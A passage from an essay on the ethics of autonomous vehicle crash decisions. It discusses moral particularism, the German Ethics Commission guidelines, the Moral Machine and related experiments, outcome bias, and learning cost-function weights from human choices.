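- The *belief* is the probability the car gives to each state. It starts at 50% for "returning" and rises to 70% when the wheels turn.
- The *reward* is a number for how good each result is.
- The *policy* assigns an action to every belief.

The belief sums up everything relevant in the past, so the car doesn't have to store old sensor readings. The best policy has the highest expected reward over the whole series of decisions, with later rewards usually counting somewhat less.

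Roff illustrates this with a tired academic who has a paper to finish. A nap would be pleasant straight away, but the academic might oversleep or wake up feeling worse. Drinking coffee, finishing the paper and going to bed early leads to more sleep in total. Waiting on the bridge is similar because it helps no one in itself, and its only benefit is a better choice afterwards.

Computers often can't solve these problems exactly, so engineers simplify them and lose any guarantee that the policy is the best one. Roff adds that a car with a learned policy may behave unpredictably when it meets something completely new. More importantly for ethics, the mathematics does not supply the reward, so engineers have to specify what counts as right before the system can learn to do it. The car's action is therefore no longer fixed in advance, but the standard for choosing it still is. Anyone who objects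 to deciding in advance has to show what is wrong with fixing that standard.

### The objection

In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014), Goodall points out that programmers have to express society's values across a range of scenarios, in a form that a computer can apply without a person's ability to discern what matters and to draw analogies. We can turn this difficulty into an argument:

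1. The right response to a crash can depend on features that appear only as events unfold.
2. A rule written in advance responds only to the features its author foresaw.
3. So a car that follows such a rule will sometimes do something that sound judgement would reject.

The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving takes roughly this position in guideline 8. It holds that a decision between one human life and another depends on "the actual specific situation", including unpredictable behaviour by the people involved. It concludes that programmers cannot standardise such decisions or make them ethically unquestionable, and that no technical system can replace a responsible driver who can judge correctly.

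The Commission supports this by noting that a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save others acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. Courts make that judgement afterwards, when they know the special circumstances, and the Commission doubts that anyone can turn such judgements into general instructions beforehand.

The Eno Center concludes from the guideline that programming an answer to the dilemma would be "futile" even if ethicists found one. That goes further than the Commission, which settled part of the answer by saying that cars should accept damage to property if this prevents injury. The Commission knew this rule would sometimes go wrong, and gave the examples of a crash that causes an oil spill from a road tanker and one that brings down a city's power grid. It adopted the rule anyway because it was technically feasible and promised the largest reduction in accidents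 in most cases.

A cost function can handle a tanker better than the rule "property before people" does. Suppose a car must either hit a parked tanker or hit a pedestrian and break their thigh, and there is a 5% chance that the tanker will catch fire and kill ten people. Hitting the tanker has an expected harm of half a death, while a broken thigh counts as about a tenth of a death on FMCSA's scale. A car that minimises expected harm would therefore hit the pedestrian, whereas the rule would make it hit the tanker. The cost function needs no special exception for tankers, but the planner must be able to recognise one and account for the risk of fire.

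The Commission also worries about who makes the decision. In its example, a driver on a hillside road sees children playing ahead and must either go over the cliff or risk killing them. A driver who chooses the cliff has accepted their own death, but if software chooses it, somebody else has made that decision for them, even if it was the correct one. This worry would remain even if the programmer had foreseen every detail. It has less force for passengers in a robotaxi, since in an ordinary taxi they would have left the decision to the driver.

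### Reasons that change direction

Some philosophers think that rules fail for a deeper reason than lack of foresight. Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of *moral particularism*, holds that moral thought does not depend on a supply of principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains the most prominent argument for particularism, which appeals to *holism* about reasons, the view that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another. The fact that a remark would be funny is often a reason to make it, but may be no reason if the remark is also offensive.

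Geisslinger's planner, which discounts the risk to people who break traffic rules, shows how this could affect a car. Suppose a pedestrian ran into the road against a red light to pull a child out of the way. Her breaking the rule should no longer count against her, and some people would say she deserves extra protection. With a fixed discount, the planner would give her risk the same reduced weight as that of anyone else who ignored the light.

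*Generalists*, who defend moral principles, reply that reasons can depend on context in a regular way. The programmers could write "apply the discount unless the person broke the rule to rescue somebody". Kant, who also defended principles, arguably thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an act only when the act is consistent with the moral law. Dancy answers that if holism is true, any principle that fitted all the cases would be a "cosmic accident". Generalists respond that whether it would be an accident depends on what goodness is, which holism alone does not settle.

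The generalists seem to be right that holism doesn't rule out a code. A utility function could suit a holist because it assigns a number to a complete outcome. It can give one number to hitting someone who ran a red light and another to hitting someone who ran it to save a child, without giving running red lights a constant weight. But nobody can write a separate number for every possible outcome, so real planners combine a few features with fixed weights, and holism is a good reason to distrust those short formulas.

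### Codes that run out

The philosopher John McDowell goes further in *Virtue and Reason* (1979), arguing that however subtle and thoughtful a moral code is, cases will "inevitably turn up" in which applying it mechanically strikes its own author as wrong. This can happen even if the author has not changed their mind, because no universal formula could ever have captured their moral outlook.

In McDowell's example, a kind person usually attends to other people's feelings, but sometimes the right thing to do will upset somebody because someone else's rights matter more. Recognising these cases is part of being kind, and a rule about feelings alone can't identify them. McDowell rejects the picture of moral reasoning as a deduction from a general principle and a fact about the situation. A planner comes close to that picture, with the cost function as the principle and the sensor data as the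 fact.

Goodall makes a more practical version of this point with Asimov's First Law of Robotics, under which a robot may neither injure people nor let them come to harm. Taken literally, it would forbid a car to brake hard to avoid a collision, because hard braking can give the passengers whiplash. But failing to brake would also violate the First Law. Goodall thinks that a set of only three laws works only for someone with common sense. Programmers could keep adding clarifications, but cars would keep encountering freak accidents and new road designs.

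The whiplash case is better evidence against absolute prohibitions than against advance rules in general. Asimov's law treats all injuries alike, while a severity function that counts a minor injury as 0.003 of a death allows the car to brake. Goodall also proposes that the car should "brake and evade" wherever the rules conflict or do not cover the situation. This is also a rule written in advance, and it applies to situations nobody foresaw, although it ignores whatever makes them unusual.

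McDowell's claim is harder to answer because it covers every formula, including a severity function. He supports it with Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who adds 2 correctly up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008. The earlier answers fitted "add 2", but they also fitted the rule the pupil turned out to be following. McDowell concludes that we can't explain even the ability to add 2 by a mental mechanism that produces each next step, so we shouldn't assume that consistent moral judgement must rest on a principle somebody could state.

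This removes one reason to think that a complete moral code exists, but it does not show that none does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that arguments of this kind seem to apply wherever we use concepts, and so reveal nothing special about morality. They would apply to arithmetic, which computers do very well. The example is more useful as a warning about testing. A car's cost function may agree with our judgement in 10,000 simulated crashes and still depart from it in the next one.

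McDowell also thinks that a virtuous person does not always weigh reasons against each other. To a brave person, danger may not count as a reason to run away at all. He calls this *silencing*. A plain sum of costs can't reproduce it, because every cost always counts for something, but software can do so with a conditional rule. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, for example, leaves progress and comfort out of the calculation once no valid trajectory remains.

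Even if McDowell is right that every code eventually fails, how often it fails matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes principles that explain why an act is right from principles that help people decide what to do. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success on the stock market is, but "have a diversified portfolio" is much better advice, even though following it will sometimes earn less than a bolder strategy. A car's programmers likewise need a rule that works well in practice, and an imperfect rule may be the best choice if the alternative goes wrong more often.

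### What the driver would have done

In guideline 8, the alternative to a rule fixed in advance is a responsible driver who can judge correctly. On the bridge, this driver has almost no time to judge. If the car and the bus are each travelling at 20 metres per second and the bus swerves when it is 30 metres away, they meet in three quarters of a second.

The features that are supposed to make the programmer's rule fail are often subtle, such as why the pedestrian crossed on red. A driver with less than a second to react is unlikely to notice them or work out what they imply, even if people can compare options very quickly in images rather than words. The objection compares the car with considered judgement, which hardly any driver can use in a crash.

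The debate about autonomous weapons includes a similar comparison. *Should we stop killer robots* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) discusses an argument by the philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser. They hold that a machine could exercise moral judgement only if people could write that judgement down as a list of principles, which they think is impossible. The article suggests that a machine may not need such a list, since it might learn from examples instead. It also describes a reply that works even if the philosophers are right.

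The reply separates three kinds of mistake. An empirical mistake is missing a relevant fact, a practical mistake is carrying out a good decision badly or too late, and a moral mistake is giving the facts the wrong weight. A machine without moral judgement may still make far fewer empirical and practical mistakes. In the article's hypothetical example, a soldier with sound judgement selects the wrong target 20% of the time and a weapon without it does so 5% of the time, so it would be strange to prefer the soldier.

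Purves and his co-authors answer that just war theory requires combatants to act for the right reasons. There seems to be little reason to apply that requirement to traffic. A pedestrian wants the car to stop at the crossing and cares little whether it does so out of respect for her. For cars, then, the comparison should depend on the total number of mistakes and how bad they are. Nobody has measured this for choices between victims, so we do not know whether the software has an advantage or how large it is.

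### In favour of deciding early

Deciding early also reduces *special pleading*, the habit of interpreting our duties in our own favour without noticing. A driver who must choose between hitting a wall and hitting a pedestrian has a strong interest in the answer, whereas citizens who settle the rule years earlier don't know which of them will be in the car.

Dancy thinks the remedy for special pleading is better judgement, which means looking again, as carefully as one can, at the reasons in the case. Generalists find this unrealistic even for people with plenty of time, and the driver on the bridge has no time to look again.

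Rules may also make behaviour easier to predict. Dancy disputes this, arguing that we can mostly rely on people to do what is right in the circumstances. A review of his book *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contrasts two imaginary people. Gerry is predictable because he accepts a set of moral principles, and Patty because she reliably assesses the reasons in each case. Other people can learn Gerry's principles beforehand, but to predict Patty they have to assess each case as well as she does. A cyclist next to an unfamiliar car would probably prefer it to follow principles that can be learned beforehand, as Gerry does.

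Every exception that makes a rule fairer, such as one for pedestrians who are rescuing someone, also makes the car harder to predict. A generalist therefore can't fully claim both the flexibility of a rule with many exceptions and the predictability of a simple one.

Particularists object that people who rely on rules become inflexible. Dancy describes someone who refuses to make the decision the facts obviously support because they cannot see how it would be consistent with an earlier one. This is a real vice, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, much of the work comparing rules with expert judgement in other fields suggests that rules do better. The main study it cites compares clinicians' predictions with mechanical ones. This evidence is only indirect, because a verdict about whom a car should hit does not turn out true or false the way a prediction does.

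The clearest advantage of fixing the rule in advance is that other people can examine it before anyone gets hurt. The Ethics Commission's guideline 12 asks for public guidance on how to program automated vehicles, with review by an independent body. The public can't debate a particular driver's split-second decision in advance. Cars running the same code also treat similar cases alike, while a tired or prejudiced driver may swerve for one pedestrian and not for another. The disadvantage is that a mistake in the code affects every car that runs it.

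### What the standard leaves out

So the second premise of the objection is false as stated. Nobody foresaw this bus on this bridge, but the standard still measures how bad it would be to hit it, much as a calculator can add two numbers that nobody has added before. A standard can account for any new fact that its description of the situation can represent, so the objection holds only for facts that the description can't represent.

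Goodall describes a study in which the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute fitted cars with sensors and recorders. Some drivers approached a stopped queue at high speed and abruptly changed into an empty turning lane. In the sensor data, this maneuver often looked the same as a near-crash. The researchers could tell the difference only by watching videos of the drivers' faces for signs of alarm. A planner that uses only positions and speeds has to treat the two situations alike, however often it recalculates.

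The description may also leave out options. *Accounting for Context* (2026) imagines an experiment in which people judge that a car in a one-way tunnel should swerve sharply to avoid killing three pedestrians, when the only alternative is to carry straight on. The paper argues that with more options, swerving may still have the best consequences but be more than duty requires. We should then be less confident in the rule "swerve to save the three", because the obligation depended on how few actions were available. Programmers who apply a rule from the two-option case to real roads could get the obligation wrong.

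Engineers can reduce these gaps by adding sensors and by giving the planner more manoeuvres to choose from, but they can't close them all.

The objection also still applies to values that ought to change. The Ethics Commission holds that preventing harm to highly developed animals should take priority over simple property damage, because animals are sentient. Suppose programmers had earlier treated a dog as property and entered its purchase price as its value. The car might then hit the dog to avoid denting an expensive fence. Updating its probabilities during the event would not change that choice, because the error is in the value assigned to the dog.

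People usually revise a value like this over months or years, after argument and experience, rather than during a crash, and a software update can then correct the standard. McDowell's case is harder, because whoever wrote the code sees what is wrong with it only when the situation arises. Simulations can reveal some of these problems earlier, but others will be discovered only in a real crash, too late to help the people in it.

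### Review after the crash

In response to guideline 8, the Ethics Commission recommends that an independent public agency, such as a federal bureau for investigating accidents involving automated vehicles, systematically draw lessons from each case. Manufacturers would also report errors to a central catalogue of scenarios, which would grow as cars met new hazards on the road. A neutral body could use the catalogue to develop common standards and tests for approving vehicles. Guideline 11 requires manufacturers to keep improving systems they have already delivered, where possible and reasonable.

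The Commission would let a car revise its own safety-critical behaviour while driving only if it was sufficiently certain that the result would be safe. Cars that learned separately would gradually diverge. Under its proposals, the standard stays fixed during a crash and people can change it afterwards for the whole fleet. This division seems sensible, since the planner is fast and the reviewers have time to think.

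Choices between victims are so rare that an agency that studied only fatal crashes would learn slowly, so the catalogue should also include near-crashes and misread situations. Reviewers are also susceptible to the hindsight effects that Meder and colleagues found, and may blame a reasonable decision because it ended badly.

To guard against this, they need a record of what the car calculated as well as what it did. Suppose a car on the bridge hits the bus, which turns out to have been returning to its lane. If the record shows that the planner put the chance of the bus returning at 50% when the sensor data supported 70%, engineers should correct the prediction. If 50% was a fair estimate and reviewers still think the car should have squeezed past, they disagree with the 60 or the 150.

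## What human moral judgement is and what experiments show about it

Reviewers who disagree with the 60 or the 150 are comparing the car's values with their own. Anyone who wants a car to match human judgement makes the same comparison, but "human judgement" can mean at least five things:

- what drivers do in the moment
- what people say a car should do
- what they would accept in a car that carries them or their family
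- their considered judgement, which they reach with time, information and reflection
- their verdict once they know how the crash turned out.

One person can make several moral judgements about the same crash, and they can conflict. A driver might jerk the wheel away from a child and agree a week later that braking would have been safer. A car that copied the driver's reflex would do something the driver thinks is wrong.

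Nearly all the experiments concern life and death, though a self-driving car's planner makes far more low-stakes decisions in traffic. Michael Pflanzer and colleagues, who studied everyday driving, point out that researchers have neglected these mundane decisions (Shipman, 2025, for North Carolina State University).

### What drivers do in the moment

Nobody can stage a real crash as an experiment, and accident records do not help much. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues point out in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) that drivers who die cannot report whether they faced a dilemma, and survivors may not have noticed one. Virtual reality is the closest substitute for a real crash.

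Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, put 216 people in a simulated car and analysed the choices of 189 of them, whose average age was 24. The car drove through fog at a constant 36 km/h. Figures appeared in both lanes, and participants had four seconds to choose a lane with the arrow keys.

Almost everyone spared the larger group. When one adult stood in one lane and two or six in the other, seven of the 189 participants drove into the group. When the group had four adults, 12 did. Participants also spared children over adults and adults over old people. To check that participants weren't just avoiding small figures, the researchers added a kneeling adult as short as the child, and participants still spared the child.

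Having to drive onto the pavement made surprisingly little difference to participants' choices. Most hit one person there to save a larger group on the road, and they did so most consistently when the group had three or more people. These choices conflict with the German Ethics Commission's rule against sacrificing people who are not involved.

In the last set of trials, the empty lane led over a cliff. Participants consistently chose the cliff if it would save five or more people, and about half chose it even when it would save very few. But they were in no real danger, and some said afterwards that the car was too slow to kill anybody. One had therefore driven into the group, expecting to injure people rather than kill them.

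The biggest difference from real driving is that the participants could not brake. A car at 36 km/h covers 40 metres in four seconds, and a real driver could react and stop in less than half that distance. The experiment therefore shows whom people steer towards when they can only steer. The participants also had four seconds to choose, while a driver on Goodall's bridge might have three quarters of a second, so their choices were probably quick judgements rather than reflexes. How drivers choose between victims in a real emergency remains unknown.

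### What people say a car should do

The largest survey on the subject is the Moral Machine, a website that its designers describe as a "serious game". Visitors saw a car with failed brakes and two possible outcomes, one if it swerved and one if it stayed on course, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. Awad and colleagues collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

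The website generated dilemmas in sessions of 13. One was entirely random, and the other 12 tested six features of the potential victims (species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status), with two dilemmas for each feature. It also varied whether the car had to swerve to save a group, whether the group's members were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

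The researchers then calculated how much each feature changed a group's chance of being spared. The three strongest preferences were for humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young group's chance of being spared was 0.49 higher than an old group's. If each choice was between a young group and an old one, and the car spared exactly one, people spared the young in about 75% of cases and the old in about 25%. The preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak.

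The first two strong preferences fit the German guidelines fairly well, but the third conflicts with their ban on distinctions by age. The four characters people spared most were a baby, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman.

Preferences also varied by region. The researchers compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters:

- The *Western* cluster contains North America and many European countries.
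- The *Eastern* cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preference for the young was much weaker than in the other clusters.
- The *Southern* cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. It had a stronger preference for the young, for women and for fit people, and a much weaker one for humans over pets.

Some of this variation is associated with economic and cultural differences. People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were harsher on pedestrians who crossed illegally. People in countries with more economic inequality treated rich and poor characters less equally. People from individualistic cultures more strongly preferred to save the larger group.

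The clusters differed mainly in the strength of their preferences, not the direction. Agreement on direction helps with ranking outcomes, but a planner also needs a measure of how much worse one outcome is than another. People in two countries can both prefer to save a child and still disagree about whether a 10% risk to a child is worse than a 15% risk to an adult.

The survey can't settle that disagreement, because its scores don't separate how many people hold a preference from how strongly they hold it. Suppose everyone in one town thinks a child's life is worth slightly more than an adult's. If the victims differ only in age, everyone spares the child and the score is 1. In another town, 75% of people think one child is worth ten adults, and the rest would spare the adult. The score there is only 0.5, although most people's preference is far stronger.

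The designers acknowledge other limits in their manuscript. Visitors chose to take part, so they do not represent their countries. Every outcome was certain, unlike in the experiments that varied the probability of a crash. Visitors also could not say that a car should ignore a feature or choose at random. Someone who thinks social status should not count could base their choices on another feature, but their answers would look the same as those of someone who had never thought about status.

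### What people would accept for themselves

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, examined what happens when people imagine that they or their relatives are in the car, which the later Moral Machine did not ask its visitors to do. They ran six online surveys of Americans and paid each participant 25 cents.

In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved. In the second survey, only 23% of 451 participants approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

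The third survey asked 259 people to imagine riding with somebody else, in some cases a family member. They still tended to think that sacrificing the passengers was moral. But when they rated from 1 to 100 how likely they were to buy each kind of car, the median was 50 for one that protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised casualties. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points between different algorithms. The algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a choice for other people's cars, but only 33 as a choice for a car they would buy themselves.

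This looks like the prisoner's dilemma in the invented town, where each rider was safer with a passenger-first car whatever everybody else chose. But people did not welcome a law that binds everyone, as they should in such a dilemma. In the sixth survey, with 393 participants, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with one. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that regulation could therefore lead to more deaths by delaying the switch to safer cars.

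The prisoner's dilemma cannot explain that last result, because the law would also stop everyone else's car from protecting its passengers first. More likely, the question made people picture their own death. In the invented town, riders faced half as much risk when every car minimised deaths as when every car protected its passengers. People who were told this might answer very differently from people who were given a description of a crash in which they die.

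The purchase ratings are also hypothetical and more than ten years old, and the researchers did not necessarily expect the gap between moral approval and willingness to buy to last. Robotaxi passengers don't buy the car they ride in, so the purchase ratings may not apply to them. Still, the surveys show that the same person, on the same day, can rate one car as more moral and prefer to buy another. A car designed to follow people's moral ratings would therefore differ from one designed to follow their buying intentions.

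### What experts say when somebody argues back

People can answer a moral question on a website in seconds, without justifying their choice. *Interviews on AV ethics with Swiss and international experts*, which describes a research dataset, criticises large surveys because they often capture "unreasoned intuitions". Considered judgement is harder to study because researchers have to give people reasons to reconsider and then see which judgements they keep.

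Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025), in *All things equal*, asked each of 46 experts on self-driving cars to consider two cases. Of the experts, 33 had worked directly on developing the cars, ten had experience in related fields such as traffic control, and three worked for regulators. In the first case, a car comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the second, a boulder falls onto the road, and the car must either hit it and kill the passenger or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian.

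After each answer, the interviewer changed the details to try to change the expert's mind, for example by adding passengers or putting a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road. Eight experts changed their minds about both cases, six only about the first and two only about the second. Thirteen did not change their minds. Another 11 wavered without settling on a new position, including one who first favoured saving a school bus and then said, "that's still really hard". The remaining six avoided the question. One of them suggested tossing a coin, and said that if cars had to do so more than very rarely, the technology should stop.

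Seventeen experts cited the number of lives, the most common reason, but many attached conditions. One thought it might be acceptable for a bus to kill a person to save everyone on board, but only if this saved far more people than it killed. Others preferred to steer towards one person rather than a group because one person's movements are easier to predict, which is an engineering reason rather than a moral one.

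Ten experts thought obeying traffic rules mattered most. Ten appealed to responsibility, and most of these would not let the car swerve onto the pavement however many passengers it carried, because the passengers had accepted the risk of travelling and the pedestrian had not. Five wanted to take people's character into account, and one would save Nelson Mandela over the murderer Charles Manson. Three thought the car should always protect its passengers.

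Together, these answers resemble a cost function with penalties for breaking rules and endangering bystanders more than a plain count of casualties. But they would be weak evidence for any particular penalty. The interviewers improvised their follow-up questions, so Milford and colleagues could not compare the importance of different reasons. Most of the experts worked in Western countries, and one interview allows little time for reflection. Still, the study makes it doubtful that expert reflection leads quickly to agreement.

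### How the result changes the verdict

People make the fifth kind of judgement after the crash, when they have information the car lacked. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the result is no evidence of how good the decision was.

The classic experiment is in Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), where 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable") to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. They had all the relevant information the physician had, including the 8% risk, so the patient's death should not have changed their ratings.

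In 44% of the matched pairs of cases, students rated the decision higher when it led to a success, and in only 9% did they rate it higher when it led to a failure. Twenty students is a very small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, by Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, repeated the experiment with 692 people and again found that the outcome affected how people rated the decision.

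A related problem is *moral luck*, which Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel discussed in essays in the 1970s. Nagel imagined a drunk driver whose car swerves onto the pavement. The driver commits only a minor offence if nobody is there, but kills a person if somebody is. We tend to blame the driver more when someone dies, although the only difference is whether someone happened to be walking past. This conflicts with the *control principle*, the idea that people are responsible only for what they can control.

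A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will feel something that no bystander feels, which Williams called *agent-regret*. We would think less of a driver who shrugged and pointed out that he had done nothing wrong.

Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, tested whether people judge lucky and unlucky agents differently. In their story, a mother leaves her two-year-old son beside a full bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. In one version he drowns, and in the other he is still standing there when she returns. In one experiment, 196 people each read a single version, and in another, 95 people read both and could compare them.

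| Judgement | Effect of the drowning on people who read one version | Share of people who judged both mothers the same |
|---|---|---|
| How wrong it was | 0.44 | 89% |
| How much she is to blame | 0.39 | 87% |
| Whether it was permissible | 0.26 | 96% |
| How much punishment she deserves | 0.79 | 64% |

The middle column gives the difference between the two groups in standard deviations, so 0.79 is a fairly large effect. The effect on permissibility could be due to chance. People who read only one version judged the unlucky mother more harshly, but most of those who could compare the two versions thought both mothers were equally to blame.

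Another experiment with 566 people suggests why. Those who read that the boy drowned put the chance of an accident at 59% on average, and those who read that he was fine put it at 47%. Knowing the result made the danger look more obvious, an effect psychologists call *hindsight bias*, so the unlucky mother seemed more negligent.

### Why no function can satisfy every verdict

If people judge a choice by its result, no rule that a car applies beforehand can always agree with them. Suppose 100 cars each meet a bus on identical bridges. Every car has the same evidence that the bus has a 70% chance of returning to its lane, and every car tries to squeeze past. About 70 get through and about 30 crash. If the public praises the first group and condemns the second, it has given opposite verdicts on the same choice. The utility function had the same inputs each time, so it could give only one answer.

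If the car hit the bus, critics could still point out in about 70 cases that the bus had been about to return. The car avoids such criticism only if it has an option that people would approve of however things turned out. Staying in the lane may come closest, since a bad outcome had less effect on how people judged that choice in Meder and colleagues' experiment.

A manufacturer might therefore program its cars to minimise expected blame, which can increase expected harm. Suppose 90% of people would condemn a car that tried to squeeze past and crashed, nobody would condemn one that got through, and 20% would condemn one that hit the bus. With a 30% chance of a crash, an average of 0.3 × 90% = 27% of people would condemn squeezing past, compared with 20% for hitting the bus, so the car would hit the bus. But on the first team's scale, hitting the bus has an expected harm of 60, compared with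 45 for squeezing past.

### Whether judging by results is a mistake

The best reason to call the influence of outcomes on moral judgement a mistake is that people reject it themselves. Baron and Hershey's participants said they ought not to take outcomes into account, and then did so anyway. In Kneer and Machery's comparison, the outcome stopped affecting how much blame most people assigned once they saw both cases.

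The effect of outcomes on moral judgement also shrinks when people get better information. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń ran ten experiments with 2,043 participants and tested three ways to reduce it. Asking people to estimate the risk before they learned the result, or to imagine a different result, helped somewhat. An expert's statement of how likely the harm had been beforehand worked best.

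When we don't know what a decision-maker knew, though, a disaster is a reason to suspect a bad decision. Baron and Hershey accept this, and note that we rarely set up inquiries into policies that turned out well. If a car with an unknown planner hits someone, we can reasonably trust that planner less. The bias is to keep trusting it less after the car's records have shown what information the planner had and that its choice was sound.

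The outcome still affects some people's judgements of punishment when they compare the cases directly. Of the people who considered both mothers together, 36% thought the two deserved different punishments. *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction* reports the same pattern in later experiments, where comparing the cases roughly halved the outcome's effect on blame but the outcome still affected punishment. *Moral luck in investment contexts* argues that people consciously find unprofitable investments less moral, which is hard to explain as a mistake they would correct on reflection.

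These findings make more sense if people are judging both whether the choice was right and what should happen now that someone is dead. The result is irrelevant to the first question once we know what the evidence was, but it matters a great deal to the second. A company whose car made the best available choice and still killed a cyclist may owe the family an explanation, an apology and money. It would owe none of these to a cyclist the car had safely passed. Similarly, Williams's lorry driver is right to feel regret even though he did nothing wrong.

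A utility function needs to cover only the first question, so it can differ from verdicts that depend on luck without being defective. A designer who adjusted it to fit those verdicts would be copying a bias that most people reject when they notice it. Whether designers should copy the judgements people make without knowing the result is a separate dispute.

### Whether popular preference is a moral standard

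In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), the philosopher John Harris accused the Moral Machine's designers of "breathtakingly reckless assumptions" about what the cars can do and about the nature of morality and law. As he reconstructs their argument, they would first find out what "public morality" prefers and then aim to program cars accordingly. But a popular preference can be wrong. Visitors to the Moral Machine website spared criminals less often than dogs, for example, and few people would want a car programmed to do the same.

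Other critics appeal to human rights. Nagler and Helbing (2018) worry that the results may push politicians to follow popular votes on a matter that concerns the foundations of these rights. Franziska Poszler, who helped design the planner with the four-part risk cost, made a legal objection with Mrinalini Kochupillai and Christoph Lütge. They argue that policies based on the findings would violate human dignity and basic principles of human rights law, including the equal right to life and the ban on discrimination, according to a summary by their institute in Munich, the IEAI.

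Awad and colleagues had anticipated much of this. They wrote that public preferences should not necessarily be "the primary arbiter of ethical policy", and that policymakers need not let cars favour children. But they argued that policymakers should know what the public thinks, because people who find the rules repugnant may refuse to buy the cars or tolerate them on the roads. A government that gives children no special status will have to explain why, and should expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. They also hoped that governments would hold their own public consultations.

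This is a good answer to the charge that they wanted to turn a poll directly into code, but it fits less well with the end of their manuscript. There they look forward to a community deciding what is right and then wanting to "make sure that machines, unlike humans, unerringly follow these moral preferences", so the critics had some basis for the charge.

Public opinion can still have some authority. Paulo and Kirchmair want citizens to decide these questions, and when citizens pass a law after debate, even those who voted against it have some reason to obey it. The Moral Machine website's results don't have that authority, because its visitors chose to take part, heard no arguments and knew that nothing depended on their answers. Even in a proper vote, most democracies do not let a majority decide that men's lives count for less than women's, although visitors to the Moral Machine preferred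 to spare women in nearly every country.

*Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) makes a different objection, which would apply even if every respondent were wise. It argues that the trolley problem frames the ethics of self-driving cars as deciding what one driver should do and then making that the rule for all cars.

The results on age show how much can change when a majority preference becomes a rule for every car. Suppose 1,000 drivers a year had to choose between a young pedestrian and an old one, and chose as visitors to the Moral Machine did. About 750 old people and 250 young people would die. If programmers gave every car the majority's preference, all 1,000 victims would be old. The total number of deaths would be the same, but old people would have good reason to stay away from roads, and the 25% of people who disagreed would have no influence on what any car does. Visitors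 to the Moral Machine chose which of two groups a single car should spare, but were not asked whether they wanted every car to make the same choice.

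## Learning the utility function from human choices

People can usually say which of two crashes is worse, even if they cannot say how much a child's safety is worth compared with an adult's. If enough people compare enough crashes, a computer can look for the numbers that best fit their answers. Programmers would not have to pick values such as 60 or 150 themselves.

Goodall proposed something like this in 2014, by analogy with machine translation. Experts had spent years writing translation rules, and programs that learned from examples did much better. Morals might also be easier to learn from examples than to write down. His proposal has three phases, which carmakers would introduce as the technology allowed:

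1. The car follows rules that nearly everyone accepts, such as preferring property damage to injury and injury to death.
2. A neural network learns from simulations and from recordings of crashes and near-crashes. People score the possible actions as more or less ethical, without the time pressure of a real crash. The rules from the first phase stay in force, and the network handles only the cases they leave open.
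3. The car explains its decisions in ordinary language, so that engineers can find out why it did something unexpected and correct it.

Goodall compared this to raising a child, whose parents enforce limits while the child learns to think about right and wrong. Without limits, a network trained on too narrow a set of crashes could learn unintended values. He also warned against simply copying how people drive. A driver might push a neighbouring car into oncoming traffic to save himself, and a network that imitated him could learn to do the same.

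### From choices to weights

The simplest way to turn choices into numbers is *discrete choice modelling*, which transport researchers also use to study why people take the bus or the car. It describes each option by a list of features, *x*, and gives each feature a weight, β. The utility of option A is the weighted sum:

U(A) = β₁x₁(A) + β₂x₂(A) + …

People do not always choose the option with the higher utility, so the model predicts only how likely they are to choose it:

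P(A) = e^U(A) / (e^U(A) + e^U(B))

If the two utilities are equal, the probability of choosing A is 50%. If A's utility is higher by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the probability is 88%. Researchers work backwards from people's actual choices, using a computer to search for the weights that would make those choices most likely.

Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, applied this method to self-driving cars. They recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, mostly students, and excluded two who failed attention checks. Each participant made 24 choices, drawn from a set of 30, between two actions by the car. They could also reject both actions, but did so only 3.4% of the time.

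The actions differed in six features: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, how much of a full life the victim had already lived, whether the car broke the law, and environmental harm. The researchers fitted one set of weights to tasks with severe physical harm and another to tasks with mild harm or none. The table shows some of the results.

| Feature | Severe-harm tasks | Mild-harm tasks |
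|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | severe injury +0.46, death −0.70 | none +1.09, minor injury −0.03 |
| Severe psychological trauma | −1.54 | −1.99 |
| Victim not responsible for the danger | −1.90 | −0.72 |
| Victim has had very little of their life | −1.30 | −0.80 |
| Car commits a severe traffic violation | −1.87 | −0.99 |
| High environmental harm | −0.60 | −1.00 |

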